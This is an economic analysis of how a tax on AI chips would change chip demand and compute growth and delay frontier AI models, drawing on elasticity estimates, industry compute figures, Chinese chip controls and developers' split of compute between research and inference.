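A single seller with the same cost of $7,500 and the same price of $30,000, but no limit on output, could absorb most of a 50 per cent tax or none of it, depending on how demand responds to price. If demand is a straight line, buyers become more sensitive as the price rises, so the seller absorbs most of the tax. The buyer's price rises by only 6 per cent and sales fall by 8 per cent. If the elasticity of demand is the same at every price, the seller passes on the whole tax. The buyer's price then rises by 50 per cent and sales fall by 42 per cent.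 A high margin is therefore a good reason to expect the seller to absorb a tax when the margin comes from scarcity, but a much weaker one when it comes from market power.

A monopolist free to set its price would keep raising it as long as demand was inelastic, because it would earn more revenue from fewer chips. So if demand for Nvidia's chips is inelastic, something is keeping Nvidia's prices down, perhaps the wish to keep customers for the long term or the fear that they will switch to rival designs. Anthropic already buys Google's TPUs, and OpenAI is designing its own chips. Such switching would reduce Nvidia's sales but would not much change the total number of accelerators, because rival designs compete for much of the same factory capacity and memory.

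### What compute is worth to a frontier developer

How buyers respond matters more as chip supply loosens. The usual argument that frontier developers would pay the tax and carry on is based on how much they earn from compute. Dylan Patel puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt of data-centre capacity, and says that Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt. SpaceX has rented out capacity to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt.

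Suppose a megawatt costs $13 million a year and accelerators account for 60 per cent of that, or $7.8 million. A 50 per cent chip tax, passed on in full, would add $3.9 million, raising the price to $16.9 million. A developer that has agreed to pay SpaceX $25 million or more would be very unlikely to refuse that price.

But the $50 million is revenue from the machines that serve customers. Dylan Patel estimates that developers use only about 40 per cent of their compute for inference and the rest for research and development, which earns nothing right away. Averaged over all compute, revenue is $20 million per megawatt. That is $7 million more than cost, and a 100 per cent chip tax, passed on in full, would turn this surplus into a loss of $0.8 million. In the same interview, Patel also puts current revenue at $30 million to $40 million, or $12 million to $16 million averaged over all compute.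 At that level a developer roughly breaks even without any tax.

These figures are also averages, while elasticity depends on how much revenue the last megawatt brings in. A developer might earn $50 million from the megawatt that serves its keenest customers and only $15 million from the least useful one. A tax would not drive this developer out of business, but the developer could easily decide to drop the least useful tenth of its order. High average revenue is therefore a better guide to whether developers would keep competing than to how many chips they would buy.

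Spending has been growing fast. Dylan Patel estimates that capital spending on AI slightly exceeds $1 trillion in 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30 per cent of the compute that companies add this year. Each began the year with about 2 gigawatts or less and should end it with more than 5. This growth shows that they want chips very badly, but not how much a higher price would change their orders.

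### Rising prices and rising sales

The price rises of 2026, which superficially resemble a natural experiment, do not appear to have deterred buyers. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) reports that in August some of Nvidia's biggest customers learned that servers with its chips would cost over 15 per cent more in many cases. Rental prices for compute had also begun to climb. Yet in November, Kerravala reports, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70 to about 75 per cent.

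This does not prove that demand is inelastic, for several reasons. The forecast is in dollars, and raising it from 70 to 75 per cent growth adds about 3 per cent to revenue. Prices 3 per cent higher than Nvidia assumed in August would explain all of that, even if it sold no more chips. Many customers had also not yet paid the higher prices. According to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화*, Nvidia cannot easily raise prices on orders it has already agreed, so for now it bears the extra memory cost itself and will charge more on new orders. In a shortage, factory output limits sales, so demand could fall quite a lot before sales did.

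The deeper problem is that the demand curve, which gives the number of chips buyers want at each price, has been moving. If the curve is steep, buyers want nearly as many chips at a high price as at a low one. If it shifts outward, they want more at every price. An outward shift raises both prices and sales whether the curve is steep or flat, so a rise in both doesn't show how steep it is.

Suppose buyers purchase a million chips at $30,000 each in one year and 1.7 million at $34,500 each in the next. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, they would have bought 1.82 million in the second year at the old price, so the price increase reduced sales by about 120,000. If the elasticity is 2, they would have bought 2.25 million, so the increase reduced sales by about 550,000. The observed sales are the same in both cases, but the difference matters greatly for a chip tax, which works by reducing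 sales in this way. Purchases can keep growing by 70 per cent a year under a tax that has a real effect.

One reason to expect the demand curve to shift is that better models are useful for more tasks. In the theoretical model in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), businesses also adopt more complex agents as AI services become cheaper, and these agents use more compute for each job. By the same logic, a lasting tax might slow the adoption of such agents, in which case it would affect demand more after several years than after several months.

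A clean test needs a price rise unrelated to demand for AI. The memory shortage does not qualify, since AI data centres helped cause it. The 25 per cent US chip tariff of January 2026 is also a poor test, because it covers chips that pass through the country to foreign buyers and exempts those imported for domestic use (Çelebi 2026, *Trump formalizes AI chip export deal with 25% tax on China sales*).

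### Measured elasticities for AI services

Economists have better data on what people pay for the output of AI models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many language models. Several providers often sell the same open model at different prices. Since the model's quality is the same everywhere, comparing its providers comes fairly close to isolating the effect of price.

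The simplest estimate of the elasticity, which does not adjust for differences in quality between models, is 0.55. This is probably too low, since better models cost more and also attract more use. Comparing providers of the same model raises the estimate to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also adjusts for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in a model's popularity, is 1.11. Its standard error is 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5.

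The elasticity should be much lower for the market as a whole. A customer who switches to a cheaper provider still uses the same number of tokens, but these estimates count the switch as a lost sale. A chip tax would raise costs for all providers, so customers would have fewer cheaper options to switch to. Some of the measured response may also come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, because it can choose a provider automatically, based partly on price. However, the estimates cover day-to-day changes. Demirer and colleagues note that firms take time to decide how much to use AI, so the long-run response could be larger.

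The elasticity of demand for tokens still has to be converted into one for chips. For each megawatt, the developer described earlier spends $13 million, 60 per cent of it on chips, and earns $50 million from customers. If chips cost 10 per cent more, its costs rise by $0.78 million, which it can recover by raising prices by about 1.6 per cent. With a token elasticity of 1, usage falls by about 1.6 per cent, so the elasticity of demand for chips is only 0.16. A provider of open models that sells close to cost has to raise prices by 6 per cent, so its elasticity of demand for chips is about 0.6. These estimates exclude chips used for research, which no customer pays for directly.

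Other evidence is thin. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes elasticities between 0.2 and 0.7 for AI computing, which it takes from research on other internet services. Citadel Securities sees signs that customers are becoming more sensitive to cost and moving to cheaper models when they don't need the best one, but this is an investor's interpretation of a price index that can fall for several reasons.

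A demand elasticity for chips between 0.2 and 1 seems a fair guess. The next table gives the effective elasticity for that range and for a case where demand is more sensitive to price.

| Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity 0.1 | Supply elasticity 0.5 | Supply elasticity 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

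Uncertainty about demand changes the estimated reduction in chip sales a lot if supply is flexible, but barely changes it if supply is rigid. With a supply elasticity of 2, a 50 per cent tax reduces chip sales by 7 per cent when the demand elasticity is 0.2 and by 24 per cent when it is 1.

### What could make demand more elastic

A limit on borrowing would make buyers cut their chip purchases fastest when prices rise. Suppose a developer can raise at most $50 billion for data centres. If chip prices rise, it has to buy fewer chips, however valuable the compute is. If the whole sum went on chips, the elasticity of demand would be exactly 1. If chips take 60 per cent of the budget, and the buildings and power equipment for each chip cost the same as before, the elasticity is about 0.6. A 50 per cent rise in chip prices then means 23 per cent fewer chips.

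This limit may not be far off. Dylan Patel's firm expects about $11 trillion of capital spending on AI from 2024 to 2029, with around $5 trillion of it coming from credit. If chips were 60 per cent of that spending, a 50 per cent tax on all of them, fully passed on, would add $3.3 trillion to the total. Raising it all from lenders would increase the borrowing by two thirds. Patel guesses that Meta, which recently borrowed at 5 to 6 per cent, would be willing to pay 8. On $45 million of equipment per megawatt, an extra 2.5 percentage points would cost about $1.1 million a year, which a profitable developer can afford. The greater danger for developers is not higher interest rates but lenders refusing to lend at all. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, notes that developers must already pay for new research and for the infrastructure to serve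 customers at the same time.

Weak revenue would have a similar effect. If the developer in the example earned $25 million per megawatt from customers instead of $50 million, it would take in $10 million across all of its compute and spend $13 million. It would need investors to cover the gap, and a tax would widen it when they had most reason to worry. Revenue could fall because rivals offer similar models for less, or because developers hold back their best models for safety reasons. Dylan Patel thinks holding back models has already slowed the growth of revenue per megawatt.

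When a tax makes chips more expensive, developers have more reason to improve their algorithms so they can get the same results from fewer chips. This makes demand for chips more elastic, but it does less for safety than other cuts in purchases, because research slows by less than one would expect from the drop in chips bought.

More efficient AI can also increase demand for chips. If an improvement halves the compute needed for each answer and providers pass the saving on to customers, the price of an answer halves. If the price elasticity of demand for AI services is 0.5, usage then rises by 41 per cent and total compute falls by 29 per cent. If the elasticity is 1.5, usage rises by 183 per cent and total compute grows by 41 per cent, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Demirer and colleagues think their estimates are evidence against the paradox in the short run but don't rule it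 out over longer periods, when firms have had time to find new uses for cheaper AI.

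## How much later the next frontier models arrive

A chip tax delays the next frontier model until growth in compute makes up for the missing chips. Frontier compute grows so fast that even a large shortfall usually delays the model by only months.

### From fewer chips to months of delay

Let G be the factor by which a frontier developer's compute grows each year. A tax at rate t leaves the developer with (1+t)^(−ε) times the chips it would otherwise have, where ε is the effective elasticity. If a model needs a fixed amount of compute, the developer reaches that amount d years late, where G^d = (1+t)^ε. Taking logarithms gives

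delay in years = ε × ln(1+t) ÷ ln G

Suppose the tax is 100 per cent and compute grows fourfold a year. At an elasticity of 1, the tax halves the number of chips and causes a delay of 6 months, which is how long compute takes to double. The delay is 1.8 months at an elasticity of 0.3, and half a month at 0.08, which is roughly the value when chipmakers can hardly change their output. Raising the tax rate lengthens the delay less than proportionally. At an elasticity of 1, tripling the rate to 300 per cent only doubles the delay, to 12 months.

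The first models released under a new tax would arrive almost on time, because developers keep the chips they already own. The full delay takes a few years to build up. If the tax halves chip purchases and compute would otherwise quadruple each year, a developer ends the first year with 2.5 times its starting compute instead of 4 times, which puts it about 4 months behind. After two years it is 5.5 months behind, and the delay then levels off at 6 months.

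The right value of G is uncertain, because different parts of the industry grow at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, puts annual growth at fivefold for the compute used to train frontier language models, but only 2.5-fold for the computing power of chips sold worldwide. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The table applies the formula to each of these growth rates with a 100 per cent tax.

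| What is growing | Growth per year | Delay at elasticity 1 | At 0.3 | At 0.08 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power of chips sold worldwide | 2.5× | 9.1 months | 2.7 months | 0.7 months |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4× | 6.0 months | 1.8 months | 0.5 months |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5× | 5.2 months | 1.6 months | 0.4 months |

Newer spending figures suggest growth near the top of this range. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists estimates from November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 per cent a year, so if developers got the full improvement, Anthropic's compute would be growing about sixfold a year and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold. The true figures are probably lower, because chip rental prices rose in 2026.

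This pace can't last long, because frontier developers can outgrow the chip supply only by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic and OpenAI had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that two companies that start with 20 per cent and grow a third faster than everyone else would use about 80 per cent within five years. Their growth would then have to slow towards the industry's rate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer to complete, which also slows growth. Once growth slows, a tax that would now delay the next frontier models by five months would delay them by perhaps nine.

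Chips are also only part of the cost of compute. If they account for a share s of that cost and makers pass on the whole tax, the price of compute rises by s × t, and the delay becomes ε × ln(1 + s×t) ÷ ln G. With chips at 60 per cent of the cost, a 100 per cent tax raises the price of compute by 60 per cent. At fourfold growth, the delay falls from 6 months to 4.1 at an elasticity of 1, and from 1.8 months to 1.2 at 0.3. This formula applies to elasticities measured against the price of compute. An elasticity measured against the price of chips, such as the 0.08 above, already reflects chips' share of the cost, so applying the correction would count it twice.

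### Why the delay does not keep growing

A constant tax delays every future model by about the same amount of time. If the tax halves the number of chips, for example, compute that was growing fourfold a year still grows fourfold a year, but from a lower level. On a graph of compute over time, the curve shifts to the right without getting flatter.

Slower growth in compute delays frontier models much more than a constant tax does. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer can reach 64 times today's compute in 3 years. A constant 100 per cent tax at an elasticity of 1 would extend that to 3.5 years, whereas cutting growth to twofold a year would extend it to 6. For a model that needs 4,096 times today's compute, the tax still adds only half a year, while the slower growth adds six years.

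To cut growth in compute from fourfold to twofold a year, a tax has to leave developers with half the compute they would have had without it after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. If the elasticity is 1, 1+t must double every year, which gives tax rates of 100, 300 and 700 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, it must quadruple every year, which gives rates of 300, 1,500 and 6,300 per cent. A law could set rising rates in advance, but they would soon be far higher than a legislature would be likely to pass.

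The delay grows for a while because the effective elasticity rises as chip supply adjusts. If the elasticity rises from 0.08 to 0.4, the delay from a 50 per cent tax at fourfold growth increases from about nine days to six weeks and then stays there.

Better hardware also offsets the tax over time. A 100 per cent tax doubles the price of compute, but if performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, the taxed price returns to its old level after 1.7 years. Developers could then afford as much compute as before the tax, though still less than they could have without it. The effect of a fixed dollar charge per chip erodes faster, because each new chip does more work for the same charge.

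A fixed charge per unit of computing performance has the opposite effect. If it starts equal to the untaxed price, it is 149 per cent of that price after one year and 222 per cent after two, because the untaxed price keeps falling. In time the charge makes up most of what buyers pay, so cheaper hardware no longer makes compute much cheaper. At an elasticity of 1, this would gradually lower growth from fourfold to about 2.7-fold a year. It is the mildest way to slow growth without a vote on a new rate.

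### Better algorithms

Developers also make progress by getting more out of each chip. Researchers measure this by how much the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found it falls by a factor of two to six a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between two and 50. The data behind all such estimates are poor, partly because companies no longer publish how much compute they use.

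Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If the software gains arrive regardless of what happens to chips, G in the formula becomes 15, and a 100 per cent tax at an elasticity of 1 delays the next frontier models by 3.1 months instead of 5.2. If software improves tenfold a year, the delay is 2.1 months.

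But researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If all software progress depended on compute in this way, the tax would slow algorithms too. Software would then increase both the yearly growth of effective compute and the tax's effect on it by the same proportion, so the two changes would cancel and the delay would return to 5.2 months. The actual delay is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

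Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress depends on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older type of network it replaced. The transformer is about 6 times as efficient in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in one with 30 times as much compute. Extending the trend to a run of 10^23 FLOP gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention comes from applying a few old ideas at a larger scale, and fewer chips would mean smaller gains. But the experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic.

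The cost of using AI falls even faster than the compute needed to train it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later another model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. If a tax had doubled the later price, each question would still have cost less than 1/350 of what it did in January 2025.

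The price of running a finished model at a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, which cancels a doubling of the price in a little over three months. The decline is fastest just after a new level of performance appears, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. It affects a tax meant to slow the use of AI much more than one meant to delay new models. The 13-fold figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers as well as better software. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a yearly fall of 5 to 10 times and attributes only about a threefold fall to algorithms. Because the 13-fold figure doesn't measure growth in training compute, it would be a mistake to use it that way in the delay formula.

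### What happens to capability when compute slows

A delay in compute matters only if capability follows compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two parts:

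time horizon = F(A × C)

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Here C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. λ measures how much experiments speed up research, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Since horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, they conclude that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithmic growth rate halves, so the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every 7.

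The paper checks this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay the same and only the compute changes. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and halving training compute shortened it by roughly 27 per cent. The fit is good, but it rests on only two families, and the gains seem to level off slightly in the largest models. When the paper's model of AI progress also includes human researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

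They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. The dates are outdated, because horizons have since doubled in as little as four months, but the comparison between the two paths is still useful. The delays are this long because compute growth stays slow year after year. In the same model, a constant chip tax would cause only the fixed shift.

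Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research and labour does not, which rules out an explosion of progress driven by software alone. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI-assisted research could keep accelerating in this way, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. It could if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it gets done per unit of compute both rise fast enough. An AI that can do every task still runs in too few copies if each one needs a great deal of compute, and even when each copy needs little, any tasks that still need people limit the pace.

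Tadepalli estimates that when cumulative research effort doubles, the share of tasks doubles 3.45 times and research per unit of compute doubles 1.07 times. Progress accelerates if both numbers are above one, and it does so in 49 per cent of simulations. In that case growth in chips would no longer determine how fast progress is, and a fixed shortfall would cause a shorter and shorter delay as progress sped up. But the model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a shortage of compute for experiments or training could also slow research, and a tax would make such shortages worse.

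Fewer chips would somewhat slow even AI-run research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that outdoes the best human experts in every scientific field. It assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. Without a tax, the period lasts 18 months. With half the compute throughout, the same equations give about 22 months. A 100 per cent tax would reduce the number of chips by 5.6 per cent if supply is rigid, which would lengthen the period by only about ten days.

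*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post, estimates that a company with a tenth of the R&D compute would go through such a period about 6 times more slowly, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. Under the rule in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the same cut in compute would slow the pace at any given capability only 3.2 times. The higher estimate accounts for smaller final training runs as well as fewer experiments and AI researchers, which may explain part of the difference.

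### Chinese laboratories under chip controls

China is the closest thing to a real test, because US export controls have made advanced chips scarce there. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent announced in November 2026 that its next model would be late and that development would slow. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, delayed its next release because of the latest restrictions. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, and it plans to train its next model on Chinese chips. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research expects companies that do little besides AI, such as Z.AI and Moonshot, to face the most pressure.

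Scarce compute seems to affect release dates fairly quickly, but it is harder to tell how much of the delay it explains. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also blames immature Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). A company that moves to unfamiliar chips has to rewrite software, whereas a taxed developer would keep the hardware it knows. Any company with a late model also has a reason to blame the US government.

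Comparing the United States and China gives a rough check on the delay formula. The United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing and China about 10 per cent, according to one estimate cited by EconoTimes. If computing grows fourfold a year, that sevenfold gap should put China about 17 months behind. Yet in October, Epoch AI found that the best openly downloadable model on its tests of hacking skill, from Z.AI, was only 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. Ahmed estimates that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months.

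Part of the explanation may be that better algorithms spread. If Chinese developers share in software progress of 3 to 10 times a year, the formula with effective compute gives a gap of about 9 months at the slowest rate and 6 months at the fastest. The close match could easily be luck, because national totals don't show how much compute each company uses, and some Chinese companies rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. Chinese developers can also learn from more advanced American models. Leaders slowed by a tax would have nobody ahead to copy, so the same shortfall might delay them longer.

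### Overhang and the timing of a slowdown

Months of delay are more useful at some times than at others. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero argues that a slowdown should cover the "critical window", the range of capabilities just below the dangerous ones. Safety researchers can do their most useful work in that window because they can experiment on systems that closely resemble the ones they worry about. A pause that ends before the window opens only postpones it.

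A slowdown can even shorten the window because of overhang, the unused potential that builds up as chips and algorithms keep improving while a rule holds back training. Once the rule ends, developers can move faster than usual. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates that if compute doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late can repeat the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It can use the rest to go faster or to work on safety.

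To apply Calero's argument to a chip tax, suppose that the critical window covers a fourfold rise in compute, which normally takes a year, and that a 100 per cent tax halves purchases.

| When the tax applies | Time to cross the window |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 12 months |
| From long before the window until after it | About 12 months |
| From the moment the window opens | 17 months |
| For two years, ending as the window opens | 8 months |

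A permanent tax that starts before the window opens delays the window but doesn't lengthen it. If the same tax starts as the window opens, it lengthens the window by five months, because purchases drop while developers are crossing it. If the tax instead ends as the window opens, purchases jump back to normal and developers cross the window four months faster than with no tax. With an elasticity of 0.3 instead of 1, starting the tax as the window opens adds only about six weeks.

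Nobody will know exactly when the window opens, though, so Calero prefers rules that regulators can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. Calero also notes that more time in the window is harmful if nobody uses it well, because thieves have longer to steal a model. Announcing a change in a chip tax creates another problem, because buyers who expect a higher rate will stock up beforehand and buyers who expect repeal will wait. Waiting deepens the slowdown before repeal and strengthens the rebound after it.

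A tax should cause less overhang than a fixed limit on training, because developers can still buy and use more chips each year. Calero calls this a release valve, since companies become willing to pay more as AI becomes more useful. With a fixed limit, every improvement in hardware and algorithms makes the limit cheaper to exceed, so more companies and countries could exceed it and would gain more by doing so. The drawback of a tax is that it slows development less over time.

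However, hardware may improve more slowly during a long slowdown. Chip makers learn by making chips and spread their research costs over the chips they sell, so Calero expects several years of weaker demand to slow hardware progress and reduce the overhang. If a tax halved sales in a market that grows 2.5-fold a year, makers would reach any given level of experience about nine months late. In the extreme case where all progress came from experience, performance per dollar would end up about a quarter lower than without the tax, and the nine-month delay would grow by at least four months. The present shortage limits both the delay and the loss of hardware progress, because a tax barely reduces chip sales while chips are scarce.

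## Training, research and everyday use under one tax

The delays calculated so far would apply if a developer with 10% fewer chips did 10% less of everything. But a developer can cut some uses more than others, because it can switch the same chips between training frontier models, running research experiments, serving customers and predicting protein structures. The tax on a chip is the same for all of these uses.

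### A tax already paid

A chip tax is a sunk cost, because a company that has paid it can't get the money back by using the chip differently. Suppose running an accelerator for an hour costs 20 cents in electricity and upkeep and earns 50 cents. The owner gains 30 cents by running it, whether the chip cost $30,000 or, with a 100 per cent tax, $60,000. But a compute tax of 40 cents an hour would raise the running cost to 60 cents, so the owner would save money by switching the chip off.

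A chip tax therefore changes how people use chips only by making chips scarcer. If the price of renting a chip rises from $2.00 to $2.50 an hour, people stop running work that is worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they would pay the tax through higher rent. Companies that own their chips face the same price indirectly, since they could rent out the hours they use themselves. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh interview, Dylan Patel describes SpaceX and Meta as weighing rental income against their own use. If chipmakers absorb the tax, as they probably would during the present shortage, rents and chip use will hardly change.

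A tax usually has the advantage of cutting the least valuable work first. But Calero points out in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that the buyers willing to pay most may also bring the most risk. This is likely if the main worry is AI that speeds up AI research, because a developer that expects such a speed-up will outbid almost anyone for chips.

### How developers divide their compute

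Recent estimates put R&D at half or more of a frontier developer's compute. For 2025, Epoch AI finds a roughly even split between R&D and other uses at OpenAI, and it takes Anthropic's spending from reports in The Information. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) describes newer figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing.

| Developer and period | R&D | Inference | Basis |
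| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Reported figures, via Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% ($4.1 billion) | About 40% ($2.7 billion) | Press reports, via Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Under a third | Company filing and an estimate, via Downing |
| Leading developers, August 2026 | 60% | 40% | Dylan Patel's estimate, via Dwarkesh |

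These figures mostly measure money, and the price of an hour of compute varies. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 and bought about half of that compute on short-term deals that cost much more than its long-term contracts, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). If it used the expensive half mainly for one purpose, the split of spending between uses would differ from the split of chips.

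Calero estimates that final training runs use about a tenth of R&D compute, but admits that the evidence is thin. The figure comes from Epoch AI's work on OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share of OpenAI's spending that went to final runs at 9.6 per cent, and adds figures for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai (12.3 per cent) and MiniMax (22.6 per cent). Most of the rest goes to experiments, synthetic data (training material that a model writes) and models that the company never releases. Epoch AI counts only the run that produced the released version of a model as final, and excludes the trial runs that prepared for it.

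The sample is only three companies, and the estimate for each is very uncertain. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

Patel's estimate is somewhat higher. Patel puts research at 50 per cent of all compute and developing the models themselves at 10 per cent, so development is a sixth of R&D. But Patel also says that the main training stage of Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. That is under 2 per cent of what a 2-gigawatt fleet can do in a year.

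Very little of a chip tax would fall on training frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for roughly 30 per cent of new compute. If they use 60 per cent of that for R&D, and a tenth of their R&D compute for final training runs, about 18 cents of each dollar of tax would fall on their R&D, including about 2 cents on final runs. Other frontier developers would add to both amounts, but Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

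### What a developer cuts first

A final training run uses so little of a developer's total compute that the developer could avoid cutting it under almost any plausible tax. To slow development, the tax has to reduce experiments, and whether it does depends on how much the developer values them compared with serving its least profitable customers.

A developer that allocates compute sensibly moves it between research and inference until the last megawatt is worth the same in both. When it loses some compute, it cuts most from the use where the value of the last megawatt rises more slowly as compute is removed. A developer with many customers who pay little more than their compute costs loses little profit by dropping them, and it hardly cuts research if every remaining experiment matters to the next model.

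The table applies this to a developer that uses 60 per cent of its compute for R&D and loses 10 per cent of its total compute. The delay is based on the assumption that new models depend on R&D compute and that this compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year.

| Which use responds more to dearer compute | Fall in R&D | Fall in inference | Delay to new models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R&D, five times as strongly | 15% | 3% | 6 weeks |
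| Both equally | 10% | 10% | 4 weeks |
| Inference, five times as strongly | 4% | 19% | 10 days |
| Only inference | None | 25% | None |

A large enough loss of compute reduces the amount left for research, whatever the developer prefers. If a tax halved this developer's compute, the developer would have a sixth less for R&D than before, even if it stopped serving customers.

Dylan Patel's account points towards the lower rows. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he says Anthropic and OpenAI are already moving compute from inference to R&D, and he expects them to continue even as each megawatt of inference earns more. Dwarkesh Patel objects that shareholders would resist. A developer with 20 gigawatts that moved a tenth of it from customers to training could give up $200 billion a year in revenue. Dylan Patel replies that executives and boards would still choose to build more advanced AI,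 because they expect it to be worth more than the profits they give up.

The evidence for a shift during the summer of 2026 is indirect. Patel infers it because Anthropic keeps adding compute while its revenue grows more slowly than it did earlier in the year. But revenue growth can slow for other reasons. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private research firm, reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames unpopular models and stronger competition.

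Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence. Inference seems to have fallen from about 40 per cent of the company's compute spending in 2025 to less than a third in early 2026, although the two figures may define inference differently. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve its successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this would give up a lot of ordinary business before it cut research.

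### When customers pay for the research

The same interview also supports the opposite case. Patel says that a developer can spend $10 on inference, earn $50 and put the profit into training, and that developers run as much inference as they do only so that their training fleets can grow. A developer that turned away profitable customers to protect this year's experiments would then have less money for next year's.

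Whether this matters depends on how much money the developer has to spare. Suppose a developer uses 60 of its 100 megawatts for R&D and 40 for inference. As in the earlier example, a 50 per cent chip tax raises its cost per megawatt from $13 million to $16.9 million. The developer drops the 10 megawatts of inference that earn only $15 million each and tries to keep all of its R&D.

| | Inference earns $50 million per megawatt on average | Inference earns $35 million per megawatt on average |
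| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue before the tax | $2,000 million | $1,400 million |
| Cost of compute before the tax | $1,300 million | $1,300 million |
| Revenue with 30 megawatts of inference | $1,850 million | $1,250 million |
| Cost of 90 megawatts with the tax | $1,521 million | $1,521 million |
| Left over | $329 million | –$271 million |

The first developer can keep all of its research. The second has to find $271 million. If it can't get the money from lenders or investors, it must cut 16 of its 60 megawatts of R&D, or 27 per cent, and its inference shrinks by 25 per cent.

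Anthropic's earnings resemble the second developer's. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, when it made its first operating profit. The figure then rose to 58 cents, and Sacra reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter. A 50 per cent chip tax that raised all of Anthropic's compute costs by 30 per cent would add about $3 billion a quarter.

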